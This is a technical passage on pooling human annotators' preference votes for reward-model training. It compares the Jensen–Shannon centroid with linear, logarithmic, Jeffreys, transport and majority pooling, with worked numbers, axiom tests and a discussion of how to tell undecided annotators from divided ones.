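For large majorities there is also a handy approximation. When r is small, q is close to 1, so ln(1 + 1/q) is close to ln 2. The 1 inside ln(1 + 1/r) is negligible next to 1/r, so that term is close to −ln r. The equation becomes a ln 2 ≈ −(1 − a) ln r, and therefore

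1 − q ≈ 2^(−a/(1 − a))

The minority's share is about 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of majority votes per dissenting vote, so each additional majority vote per dissenter roughly halves it. The formula is exact for an even split and within 0.02 of the exact share for any majority. With four votes for A to each one for B, B's share is about 2⁻⁴, or 0.063, against the exact 0.059. At nine to one it is about 2⁻⁹, or 0.002, and at 95 to 5 it is about two in a million. At 99 to 1 it is about 10⁻³⁰, and a program that stores q as an ordinary floating-point number will round the target to exactly 1.

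The same thing happens with more than two answers. If a share vₓ of the hard votes goes to answer x, the centroid's probabilities qₓ satisfy

vₓ ln(1 + 1/qₓ) = the same constant for every answer

Suppose five of the ten annotators prefer A, three prefer B and two find the responses about the same. The mean is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the centroid is about (0.635, 0.261, 0.104). The centroid gives A nearly two thirds of the probability with only half of the votes, and it reduces the share of the two undecided annotators by almost half.

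Panel size also matters, although the centroid of a given panel depends only on its vote shares. If many panels are drawn at random from a large population in which 70 per cent would vote for A, the pan means average 0.70 whatever the panel size. The centroids also average 0.70 for panels of one, because a single vote is its own centroid, but they average about 0.73 for panels of three and 0.79 for panels of ten, and approach 0.82 as the panels grow. A developer who enlarges the panels will therefore push the targets further towards the majority, even if opinions haven't changed. In a dataset with panels of different sizes, questions with the same split in public opinion will on average get different targets.

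### Why a dissenter counts for so little

This happens because each annotator can add at most ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. An annotator who votes for B adds exactly that much when the target gives B no probability.

KL divergence is the natural comparison, taken from the annotator's distribution to the target, KL(pᵢ, q). A B voter's cost is then −ln r, which grows without limit as B's share approaches zero. In this direction hard votes are harmless as long as the target gives some probability to every answer that someone chose. Nielsen recalls an identity that shows which target minimizes the sum. For any target q, and with p̄ for the weighted mean of the annotators,

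Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ, q) = Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ, p̄) + KL(p̄, q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p̄. The mean, or linear pool, is therefore the minimizer.

This identity also explains a likely confusion over names. *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances* (Nielsen, 2021) extends the JS divergence from two distributions to a group, as the weighted average of KL(pᵢ, p̄), which measures the group's spread around its mean. A developer who finds the target with the smallest average KL divergence from the group will get the mean, even though the minimum value is called a Jensen–Shannon divergence. The centroid minimizes a different sum, which uses a separate midpoint between each annotator's distribution and the target.

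To see how the cap changes the balance, start from any target and move a little probability from A to B. Each B voter's cost falls and each A voter's cost rises, at these rates:

| Divergence | Fall in cost per B voter | Rise in cost per A voter |
|---|---|---|
| KL from vote to target | 1/r | 1/q |
| JS | ½ ln(1 + 1/r) | ½ ln(1 + 1/q) |

At the mean of the loan votes, q = 0.7 and r = 0.3. Under KL, the total pull is 3/0.3 = 10 from the three B voters and 7/0.7 = 10 from the seven A voters, so the target stays there. Under JS, the total pull is 2.20 from the B voters and 3.11 from the A voters, so the target moves towards A until both pulls equal 2.80, at q = 0.817.

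As B's share shrinks, a B voter's pull grows in proportion to 1/r under KL but only like the logarithm of 1/r under JS. The JS pull has to grow slowly because the pulls over the whole range from r = 1 down to r = 0 must add up to no more than ln 2. It still grows without limit, so the centroid leaves a minority an exponentially small share rather than removing it completely.

The total costs for the ten loan votes put the three obvious targets side by side.

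| Target for A | Summed JS | Summed KL from votes to target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (mean) | 1.85 | 6.11 |
| 0.817 (centroid) | 1.79 | 6.51 |
| 1 (majority verdict) | 2.08 | infinite |

The JS objective is shallow here, as moving from the mean of 0.70 to the centroid of 0.817 lowers the sum by only 3 per cent. For larger majorities, though, ignoring the minority gives a lower sum than representing it in proportion. At 8 to 2, the sum is 1.39 for the majority verdict and 1.44 for the mean. At 9 to 1, the sums are 0.69 and 0.85, and the centroid's sum is only about 0.001 lower than the majority verdict's.

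Elsewhere in machine learning, people choose the JS divergence because it discounts labels that don't fit. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, use it to train image classifiers when some labels are wrong. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, a classifier learns quickly but ends up fitting the wrong labels. With mean absolute error, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted probabilities and labels, the classifier is less affected by wrong labels but learns slowly. Englesson and Azizpour prove that a weighted, rescaled version of the JS divergence lies between these two losses. With a weight π on the label and 1 − π on the prediction, it approaches cross-entropy as π goes to 0 and half the mean absolute error as π goes to 1.

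The weight π in the JS divergence determines where the centroid falls between the mean and the majority verdict. For a group of hard votes, the mean is the target with the lowest cross-entropy, and the majority verdict is the target with the lowest absolute error. Ordinary JS divergence sets π to ½. For the 7 to 3 split, this gives a target of 0.817, while a weight of 0.1 gives 0.72 and a weight of 0.9 gives 0.96. Setting π to ½ makes the divergence symmetric, but fair pooling does not obviously require symmetry between an annotator and a target.

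Whether the discount is desirable depends on whether the dissenting labels are mistakes or real preferences. Englesson and Azizpour's theory assumes that each image has a true class and that noise has replaced some of the labels, so a loss should avoid fitting the wrong labels. The three votes for B on the loan question may be careless clicks or firm preferences, and the centroid discounts them equally in either case.

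### Softer distributions lose less

Hard votes are the worst case. Suppose seven annotators give A a probability of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.1. The two-answer equation is then

logit(q) = 0.7 logit((0.9 + q)/2) + 0.3 logit((0.1 + q)/2)

With q = 0.7, the midpoints are 0.8 and 0.4, and the right-hand side is 0.7 × 1.386 − 0.3 × 0.405 = 0.849. The left-hand side is 0.847, so the centroid is very nearly 0.70, compared with a mean of 0.66. The share of annotators who favour A is also 0.70, but this is a coincidence, and the two numbers differ at other levels of confidence.

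| Each annotator gives the preferred answer | Mean | Centroid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

The centroid is therefore much more sensitive than the mean to label smoothing. Changing each 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the centroid by almost 0.12, about three times as much as it lowers the mean. Smoothing partly reverses the centroid's shift toward the majority, so two developers who pool the same votes with the centroid can get targets as far apart as 0.82 and 0.70 if only one of them smooths the votes first.

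The centroid also depends on which side is certain, which hard votes don't record. If the seven are sure of A and the three only lean towards B, giving A a probability of 0.2, the mean is 0.76 and the centroid is 0.87. If the seven only lean towards A, at 0.8, and the three are sure of B, both the mean and the centroid are about 0.56. A minority therefore loses the most influence when it is hesitant and the majority is certain, and can keep its influence when the reverse is true.

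### When annotators almost agree

The choice between the mean and the centroid makes little difference when the annotator distributions are close together. KL and JS both belong to the f-divergences, a family of measures built from the ratio of two distributions' probabilities. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, shows that these measures agree for nearby distributions, apart from a constant factor. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives a more formal version of the result. For KL and JS the approximations are

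KL(p, q) ≈ ½ Σ [p(x) − q(x)]² / p(x)

JS(p, q) ≈ ⅛ Σ [p(x) − q(x)]² / p(x)

When two distributions are close, JS is about a quarter of KL. Between (0.70, 0.30) and (0.72, 0.28), for example, KL is 0.00098 and JS is 0.00024. Dividing every annotator's divergence by four doesn't move the minimum, so when annotators nearly agree, the two measures lead to nearly the same target.

When the annotators are close together, the Jensen–Shannon centroid is close to their arithmetic mean. The p(x) in the denominator is then almost the same for all of them, so the centroid approximately minimizes a sum of squared differences, as the mean does exactly. In Nielsen and Boltz's family of centroids, replacing negative entropy with a sum of squares makes the centroid exactly the mean. Geometric averages are also close to the mean in this case, because a logarithm is almost a straight line over a short interval.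 If seven annotators give A a probability of 0.72 and three give it 0.65, the mean is 0.699, and both the centroid and the logarithmic pool are within 0.001 of it.

"Close" here refers to ratios of probabilities. If two annotators give A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, the difference is less than 0.01, but their probabilities for B, 0.01 and 0.001, differ by a factor of ten. If half the panel gives each pair of figures, B's probability is 0.0055 in the mean and 0.0044 in the centroid, a fifth lower.

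Any two hard votes are either identical or as far apart as possible. When a dataset records one vote per person, the centroid therefore equals the mean on items where the vote is unanimous or evenly split, and favours the majority more than the mean does on all other items.

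## How the centroid compares with other ways of pooling

The centroid differs from the mean only because it uses the JS divergence to measure distance. Other measures lead to other targets, and some of those targets keep properties that the centroid loses.

### One divergence, two pools

KL divergence is asymmetric, so it gives two pooling rules. With the annotators first and the target second, the weighted sum is smallest at the mean, or linear pool, by the identity that Nielsen recalls. To put the target first, let g(x) be the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the annotators give to answer x, and let Z be the sum of g(x) over all answers. Then

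Σ wᵢ KL(q, pᵢ) = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/g(x)] = KL(q, g/Z) − ln Z

Only the KL term on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q = g/Z, which is the logarithmic pool. The survey *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) gives both derivations.

With two answers, the logarithmic pool averages the annotators' log odds. If seven annotators give A a probability of 0.9 and three give it 0.1, their log odds are 2.20 and −2.20. The average over all ten is 0.88, or a probability of 0.71. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log odds are the gap between the two answers' scores, so the logarithmic pool gives the reward model the average of the annotators' gaps.

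*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) compares the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which one group member, chosen by lottery, decides alone. *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections* (Ortega, 2024) likens the two KL minimizations to the logical operations AND and OR. An answer keeps some probability in the linear pool (OR) if at least one annotator gives it any, but in the logarithmic pool (AND) only if every annotator does.

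A single hard vote therefore reduces the other answer's probability to zero in the logarithmic pool. Suppose nine annotators give A a probability of 0.9 and a tenth casts a hard vote for B. The logarithmic pool gives A 0, the mean gives it 0.81 and the centroid gives it 0.85. If there are hard votes on both sides, g is zero everywhere and the logarithmic pool doesn't exist.

Near-certainty has a similar, weaker effect. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) pool the forecasts (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5). The logarithmic pool is about (0.03, 0.97), the linear pool about (0.25, 0.75), and the centroid about (0.19, 0.81), much closer to the linear pool. Neyman and Roughgarden defend the logarithmic result for forecasters who are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10 per cent chance happen 10 per cent of the time. A calibrated forecaster who says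 0.001 must have strong evidence. With preferences, no later outcome can show whether an annotator's 0.001 was justified, so this defence doesn't apply to the loan question.

The logarithmic pool does have one attraction when annotators compare three or more answers. Suppose one annotator firmly rejects response A and is torn between B and C, while another firmly rejects B and is torn between A and C. With Neyman and Roughgarden's numbers (0.0004 for the rejected answer and 0.4998 for each of the others), the logarithmic pool gives C 0.95, compared with 0.59 for the centroid and 0.50 for the linear pool. A developer looking for a response that no annotator objects to might prefer the logarithmic result.

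### Jeffreys, transport and majority rule

The JS divergence is one way to make KL symmetric. An older way is to add the two directions, which gives the Jeffreys divergence, KL(p, q) + KL(q, p). Nielsen places both in a single family with one adjustable parameter, and shows that the Jeffreys centroid is unique too. Adding the two KL identities shows where it lies. Apart from a constant, its objective is

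KL(mean, q) + KL(q, logarithmic pool)

For two answers, the Jeffreys centroid therefore lies between the linear and logarithmic pools. But the Jeffreys divergence has no upper limit. If one annotator casts a hard vote and another gives the opposite answer any nonzero probability, the sum of divergences is infinite for every target.

Optimal transport compares distributions by how much probability must move from one answer to another, and how far. A common version multiplies each amount of probability by the square of the distance it moves. If two responses are one unit apart, the total for turning p into q is |p(A) − q(A)|. The target with the smallest sum of these totals across annotators is then the median of their probabilities for A. Majority rule is cruder and counts only each annotator's favourite.

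The table shows the target's probability for A under each of the six rules, first with the loan votes as hard votes and then with each 1.0 softened to 0.9.

| Pooling rule | Seven hard votes for A, three for B | The same votes softened to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Logarithmic pool | undefined | 0.71 |
| Jeffreys centroid | undefined | 0.68 |
| JS centroid | 0.82 | 0.70 |
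| Transport average | 1 | 0.90 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 |

The four rules based on KL divergence differ by only 0.05 on the softened votes, but the choice among them matters much more for hard votes.

Smoothing makes the logarithmic pool usable for hard votes, but the smoothing value largely determines the result. For the same 7 to 3 split, the logarithmic pool gives A 0.71 if each vote is smoothed to 0.9, 0.86 if it is smoothed to 0.99, and 0.94 if it is smoothed to 0.999. As the smoothing shrinks, the logarithmic pool approaches the majority verdict, whereas the centroid has the advantage of settling at 0.82.

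### Six tests of a pooling rule

Another way to choose a rule is to list the properties, or axioms, it should satisfy. Koliander and colleagues examine twelve axioms and warn against judging a rule by how many it satisfies. A dictatorship, which just copies one annotator, satisfies ten. The six tests below cover situations that can arise with preference labels in practice. The table omits the transport average because its results depend on the distances between answers.

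| Test | Linear | Logarithmic | Jeffreys | JS centroid | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Equal treatment of annotators | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agreement with vote shares | yes | undefined | undefined | no | no |
| Marginalization | yes | no | no | no | no |
| External Bayesianity | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Pooling in stages | yes | yes | no | no | no |

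For the logarithmic pool and the Jeffreys centroid, a "yes" assumes that no annotator gives any answer zero probability.

**Unanimity** means that if all annotators have the same distribution, the target equals that distribution. The centroid satisfies this because the summed JS divergence is zero at that distribution and positive everywhere else. Majority vote does not, since if ten annotators each prefer A with probability 0.6, it produces a target of (1, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.4).

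**Equal treatment** means that swapping two annotators' distributions doesn't change the pooled result. The centroid meets this requirement when the weights are equal, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The requirement is weak, since the centroid meets it even when it shrinks a minority from 20 per cent of the votes to 6 per cent of the target.

**Agreement with vote shares** means that hard votes split 7 to 3 give 0.7. The centroid gives 0.82 and fails.

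**Marginalization** means that merging answers before or after pooling gives the same result. In the earlier example with five votes for A, three for B and two for "about the same", the centroid gives A about 0.635. If the developer merges B and "about the same" into "not A" after pooling, A keeps that share. If the developer merges them before pooling, the votes are split five to five and the centroid gives A 0.5. The target for A thus depends on whether the annotation form separates B from "about the same". The linear pool gives A 0.5 in both cases.

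The logarithmic pool fails this test even when all annotators agree about A. For example, if two annotators have the distributions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), both give A a probability of 0.5, but the logarithmic pool gives it 0.56 because their disagreement over the other two answers lowers the geometric means of those answers.

These failures follow from a theorem. With three or more answers, only the linear pool satisfies both unanimity and marginalization. Koliander and colleagues prove it for continuous quantities and trace it to earlier proofs for finite lists of answers. The central step is short. A developer could merge all the answers except one, so the pooled probability of an answer can depend only on the probabilities that the annotators give to that answer. Call this dependence h. Merging two answers then requires

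h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b)

where a and b are the lists of the annotators' probabilities for the two answers. A function with this property whose values stay between 0 and 1 must be a weighted sum. Unanimity then makes the weights add up to 1, which gives the linear pool. Any other rule that respects unanimity, including the centroid, must fail marginalization somewhere.

**External Bayesianity** means that new evidence has the same effect whether it arrives before or after pooling. Suppose one annotator gives A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. A fact-checker then finds an error in response B, and both annotators multiply their odds on A by four. Pooling first gives a centroid of 0.5, and multiplying its odds by four gives 0.8. If the annotators update first, their probabilities become 0.97 and 0.31, and the centroid is 0.69, so the centroid lacks this property. The linear pool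 lacks it too, giving 0.8 if pooling comes first and 0.64 if updating does. The logarithmic pool gives 0.8 in both cases, because multiplying the odds by four adds the same amount to each annotator's log odds and therefore to their average.

This test suits judgements of fact better than preferences, because two people who learn of the same error may care about it to different degrees, in which case there is no common factor.

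**Pooling in stages** means pooling subgroups first and then combining the results, weighted by size. A company might do this if it collects votes in several countries. The linear pool gives the same target this way as when everyone is pooled at once, but the centroid can give a different one. Suppose there are two votes for A and one for B. The centroid of all three votes puts the probability of preferring A at 0.77. If one country contributes a vote for each response and the other contributes a vote for A, the first country's centroid is 0.5. Combining it with the second country's (1, 0), at weights of two thirds and one third, gives 0.70. The linear pool gives 0.67 both ways.

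Taking a majority vote within each country before pooling can even change the winner. If annotators in one country vote A, A, B and those in another vote B, B, the first country counts as A with weight 3 and the second as B with weight 2, because each country is weighted by its number of annotators. A wins, although three of the five annotators chose B.

No acceptable rule passes all six tests. Koliander and colleagues show that only a dictatorship satisfies both marginalization and external Bayesianity, and a dictatorship violates equal treatment. The choice between the linear and logarithmic pools therefore depends on what the pooled numbers are for. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling may be justified procedurally, as a way of giving each person a say, but not epistemically, as a way of getting closer to the truth. They find that geometric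 (logarithmic) pooling may be justified epistemically.

The linear pool passes both tests that the centroid passes and three more, so these tests give no reason to choose the centroid over it. The case for the centroid has to rest on something else, such as a belief that many of the minority's labels are mistakes.

### Which divergences return the mean

Could a small change to the JS divergence, such as a new scale or different weights, make it return the vote shares? A theorem about Bregman divergences largely rules this out. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function F and measures how far F lies above its own tangent line:

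D(x, y) = F(x) − F(y) − F′(y)(x − y)

The tangent touches the curve at y, and D is the gap between them at x. With F(x) = x², D is the squared difference (x − y)². With negative entropy as F, D is the KL divergence. For distributions over several answers, the gradient of F replaces the slope F′.

Now average D over the annotators' values x and look for the best target y. The derivative with respect to y is

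−F″(y)(mean of x − y)

Since F is strictly convex, the average is smallest when y equals the mean. F affects how steeply the average rises on either side of the minimum, but not where the minimum is. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls this surprising.

Conversely, under mild conditions, Bregman divergences are the only losses for which the mean is always a minimizer, as Banerjee, Guo and Wang proved in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005). Chodrow (2025) restates the result for weighted groups in *Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences*: a divergence is Bregman if and only if the weighted mean is its unique minimizer for every choice of points and weights.

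The loan votes show that the JS divergence is not Bregman, because their mean is 0.70 but their JS centroid is 0.82. Rescaling the JS divergence doesn't move the centroid, and changing its weight π gives 0.70 only in the limit where the rescaled divergence becomes KL. A developer who wants a target that always matches the vote shares has to use a Bregman divergence.

Like the JS divergence, the squared difference between two distributions is symmetric, bounded and finite for hard votes. Minimizing its sum over annotators always gives the mean, which is the linear pool. Symmetry and boundedness are therefore poor reasons to choose the JS centroid over the linear pool.

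The same theory also explains why KL divergence gives two pools, depending on the order of its arguments. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) states that the best target is the mean if the target comes second, and the point whose gradient of F equals the average of the annotators' gradients if it comes first. When F is negative entropy, the gradients are logarithms, and averaging them gives the logarithmic pool. For squared differences, the gradient is 2x, so both orders give the mean.

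### The training loss is also a pooling rule

A developer can pool votes without computing a pooled target. Suppose the training data contain all ten votes on the loan question as separate examples. With enough training, a model flexible enough to give this comparison its own probability will approach the probability with the lowest average loss over those votes, so the choice of loss determines the pooling rule.

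| Loss on each separate vote | Probability of A that minimizes it |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 |
| Squared error | 0.70 |
| JS divergence | 0.82 |
| Absolute error | 1 |

Minimizing cross-entropy gives the mean because, for a hard vote, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the vote to the prediction. The average JS loss is by definition the centroid's objective divided by the number of votes, so the centroid minimizes it.

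Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Cross-entropy and squared error are proper, but the JS divergence between a prediction and a single outcome is not. A forecaster who believes A has a probability of 0.70 would get the lowest expected JS loss by reporting 0.82. Training a reward model on votes with this loss likewise pushes it to overstate the majority's lead.

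With a JS loss, the result also depends on whether the developer averages the votes before training. If the developer first averages the ten votes into the soft label (0.7, 0.3), the loss is zero when the model predicts 0.70, so the model approaches the mean. Training on the ten votes separately leads to 0.82. With cross-entropy, the two procedures give the same result. A description of training with a JS loss is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the votes were averaged first.

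The effect also doesn't require several votes on the same comparison. If a model can't distinguish ten similar comparisons with one vote each, it has to give them all the same probability, and the JS loss pools the votes as if they were all on one comparison. Someone who collects one label per item and chooses a JS loss for its stability may be using the centroid without knowing it.

A real reward model will only approximate these values, and with the JS loss it may take a long time to get close, because the loss is nearly flat where the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.01 and the next annotator votes for A. The slope with respect to the score gap is 0.99 in magnitude for the cross-entropy loss, but only 0.02 for the JS loss.

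*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) matches each proper scoring rule with its own pooling rule. It pairs the quadratic score with the linear pool, and the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, with the logarithmic pool. The pool paired with a score is easy to confuse with the pool that training on that score produces, but the two can differ, since training on votes with cross-entropy gives the linear pool.

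The two results apply to different problems. Neyman and Roughgarden consider an aggregator who receives forecasts before an event and wants to do better than a randomly chosen expert, whatever happens. Under the logarithmic score, the logarithmic pool beats the experts' average score by the same amount for every outcome. In reward training, the votes themselves are the outcomes to be predicted, and there is no later event to check them against. The prediction with the lowest cross-entropy is the mean of the votes.

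The centroid doesn't correspond to any scoring rule in this scheme either, because pooling forecasts in stages can change its result. Each of Neyman and Roughgarden's pools averages some transformation of the forecasts, as the logarithmic pool averages logarithms, so it gives the same result whether the forecasts are pooled in stages or all at once.

### Ratings with an order

Another limit of the centroid is that it ignores how far apart star ratings are. Votes for 1 star and 2 stars nearly agree, while votes for 1 star and 5 stars are as far apart as the scale allows, yet the JS divergence is ln 2 for both pairs. The formula compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same answer and adds up the results, so relabeling the answers doesn't change the divergence.

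The table compares a mild dispute with a severe one.

| Votes | JS centroid | Transport average |
|---|---|---|
| Seven for 1 star, three for 2 stars | 0.82 on 1 star, 0.18 on 2 stars | all on 1 star |
| Seven for 1 star, three for 5 stars | 0.82 on 1 star, 0.18 on 5 stars | all on 2 stars |

The transport average accounts for the order of the ratings because it penalizes moving probability across four stars more than moving it across one. For hard votes with squared distances, it puts all the probability on the whole star nearest the average rating. In the severe dispute the average is 2.2, so all the probability goes to 2 stars, which nobody chose, and the result hides the dispute.

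The linear pool ignores the order too, but its expected rating always equals the average of the annotators' ratings, which is 1.3 stars in the mild dispute and 2.2 in the severe one. The centroid's expected ratings are lower, at 1.18 and 1.73. It takes the same share of probability from the minority in both disputes, but this lowers the expected rating four times as much in the severe one, because the minority's rating is four times as far from the majority's.

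With softer distributions, the JS divergence partly reflects the order of the ratings. Suppose each annotator puts 0.8 on her chosen rating and splits the other 0.2 equally between its neighbours, or gives all of it to 2 stars if she chose 1. The JS divergence between annotators who chose 1 and 2 stars falls to 0.29, and between those who chose 1 and 3 it is 0.60. Between 1 and 4 stars it is still 0.69, the same as between 1 and 5, because the distributions don't overlap.

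## What one pooled distribution cannot record

Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B, and each would pick either one with probability 0.5. On another question, five annotators are certain that A is better and five are certain that B is. The mean is (0.5, 0.5) for both the undecided panel and the divided one. The JS centroid is also (0.5, 0.5) for both, because swapping A and B leaves each panel unchanged and so must leave its unique centroid unchanged. In both cases, training a reward model on the pooled target pushes the gap between the two responses' scores toward zero.

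In a lopsided panel, the centroid does depend on whether the annotators are split or merely unsure. It is 0.70 when ten annotators each give A a probability of 0.7, but 0.82 when seven are certain of A and three are certain of B, although the mean is 0.70 in both cases. However, a developer who sees only the 0.82 can't tell whether it came from a split panel or from ten people who each gave A a probability of 0.82. Storing the mean as well would reveal the split in this case, but not when the panel is split five against five, which is when it is most divided.

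### Dividing up the entropy of the mean

The entropy of the mean, H(p̄), measures how unpredictable an answer is if it comes from an annotator picked at random. It is the sum of two parts:

H(p̄) = Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ, p̄)

The first part is the annotators' average entropy, which measures within-annotator uncertainty. The second is their average KL divergence to the mean, which measures between-annotator disagreement. This second part is the JS divergence, extended from two distributions to many.

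The equation follows from writing each divergence as KL(pᵢ, p̄) = −H(pᵢ) − Σ pᵢ(x) ln p̄(x). Averaging over the annotators replaces pᵢ(x) in the last term with p̄(x), which makes that term H(p̄).

| Panel | Average entropy | Many-distribution JS | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten give A 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Five give A 0.8, five give A 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Five certain of A, five certain of B | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
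| Ten give A 0.7 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Seven certain of A, three certain of B | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo (2008), in *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, note that the JS divergence among many distributions is also a mutual information. Here it measures how much, on average, knowing who answered reduces uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the annotator does not help predict the answer in the undecided panel, but it fully determines the answer in the divided panel.

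The many-distribution JS divergence compares each annotator's distribution with the mean of them all, while the sum that the centroid minimizes uses a separate midpoint between each distribution and the centroid. Nielsen shows that the many-distribution divergence can be as large as the entropy of the annotators' weights, which is ln 10, or about 2.30, for ten equally weighted people. Ten annotators who each choose a different one of ten responses reach this limit. The average JS divergence to the centroid can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however many annotators and responses there are.

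### Storing the residual beside the centroid

That average JS divergence to the centroid is the residual. For the undecided panel it is 0, because every annotator's distribution equals the centroid. In the divided panel, the midpoint between a vote for A and the centroid is (0.75, 0.25), so the divergence is

½ ln(1/0.75) + ½ [0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25)] = 0.216

in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. A vote for B gives the same number, so the residual is 0.216. No panel choosing between two answers can have a larger one. A target of 0.5 is never more than 0.216 from any annotator, and the centroid's average is at least as low as that target's.

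Storing the residual with the centroid therefore distinguishes the undecided panel from the divided one. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) similarly pairs each averaged soft label for an image with a score for the annotators' own uncertainty. Such a score should be high for the undecided panel and low for the divided one, the reverse of the residual.

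The residual is an average, so very different panels can share it. Suppose two annotators are certain of A, two are certain of B and six are undecided. The centroid is 0.5 and the residual is 0.086. A panel in which five people give A a probability of 0.875 and five give it 0.125 has the same centroid and, to three decimals, the same residual, even though everyone in it has a fairly strong preference and most people in the first panel have none. The average entropy is 0.42 in the first panel and 0.38 in the second, so the centroid and residual don't determine how much of the uncertainty lies within annotators. The mean and the many-distribution JS divergence do, because subtracting the divergence from the entropy of the mean gives the average entropy. They are therefore the better pair to store for a developer who wants to know how divided a panel was.

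Neither pair identifies the dissenters or their reasons. To find reasons for disagreement, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, read samples of disputed comparisons from two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Length was a cause in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. An ambiguous request was a cause in 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in a response in 14 and 24 per cent. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, and one response rejected the idea while the other listed some. If annotators who were certain of their choices split evenly on both, the centroid would be 0.5 and the residual 0.216 each time. The necklace dispute might call for adjusting the length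 to the user, but the pet dispute needs a decision about what the assistant should be willing to recommend.

### One hard vote per person

These calculations all assume that the developer knows the annotators' distributions. If each annotator gives only one hard vote, a five-to-five split always has a residual of 0.216 and an average entropy of 0, even if every annotator chose at random. The residual then depends only on the vote count, so storing it adds no information.

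A better formula for pooling the votes wouldn't help. Imagine one large population in which everyone is undecided between A and B, and another in which half the people are certain of A and half of B. A person drawn at random from either population votes for A with probability 0.5. Ten people drawn at random split five to five 24.6 per cent of the time in both cases, and every other split also has the same probability in both. Any statistic computed from the votes therefore has the same distribution for the two populations, however many people vote.

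*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that some people may think neither response is better, which a forced choice hides. According to the paper, anonymous votes for A or B show only the overall preference, so they can't justify treating dissent as noise or building a personalized model. It finds that separating the explanations requires both repeated answers from the same annotators and an option to abstain.

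With an option such as "about the same", the pooled target can differ between an undecided panel and a divided one. If all ten undecided annotators choose that option, their target puts all its probability on it, while the divided panel's target still puts half on A and half on B. The two targets become identical again if the developer counts each tie as half a vote for A and half for B.

Both situations occur in real data. Zhang and colleagues separate comparisons that most annotators called a tie from those on which some annotators significantly preferred A and others significantly preferred B. These clashes make up 11 per cent of comparisons in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2. A developer who records only which response each annotator preferred, without ties or strength of preference, can't identify the clashes.

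### What a second answer reveals

Repeated answers can show whether annotators are individually undecided or disagree with one another, even if no annotator answers often enough to reveal her own distribution. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, explain this with a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If the four possible results each occur for about a quarter of the coins, almost all the coins must be nearly fair. A mixture of biased coins that also averaged half heads would produce more matching pairs.

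For annotators, let p be the probability that a person votes for A, and suppose her two answers are independent. In a large population,

chance that two people disagree = chance that one person changes her answer + 2 × variance of p

In both cases, two people from the same population disagree half the time. In the undecided population, two answers from one person also disagree half the time, so the variance is 0. In the divided population, nobody changes her answer, so the variance is 0.25. A panel of ten is enough to distinguish these extremes, because if all ten were undecided, the chance that none would change her answer would be 1 in 1,024.

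*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of disagreement. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items from each of four language tasks, such as detecting offensive text, and labelled them again two weeks later. Different people gave different labels 33.3 per cent of the time, and the same person changed their label 25.8 per cent of the time. By the equation above, which extends to more than two labels, within-annotator uncertainty would account for roughly three quarters of the disagreement between people. This is a rough estimate from a small group, on items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Some people may also have changed their minds during the two weeks, and none of the tasks involved choosing between chatbot responses.

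The result casts doubt on a simpler way to measure certainty, which is to count how many labels an annotator ticks. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could tick several labels for how one sentence relates to another, and 83 per cent of the responses contained only one. The paper concludes that much of the variation lies between people. But someone who ticks only one label may tick a different one later. On the same kind of task, Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators changed their label 27.4 per cent of the time.

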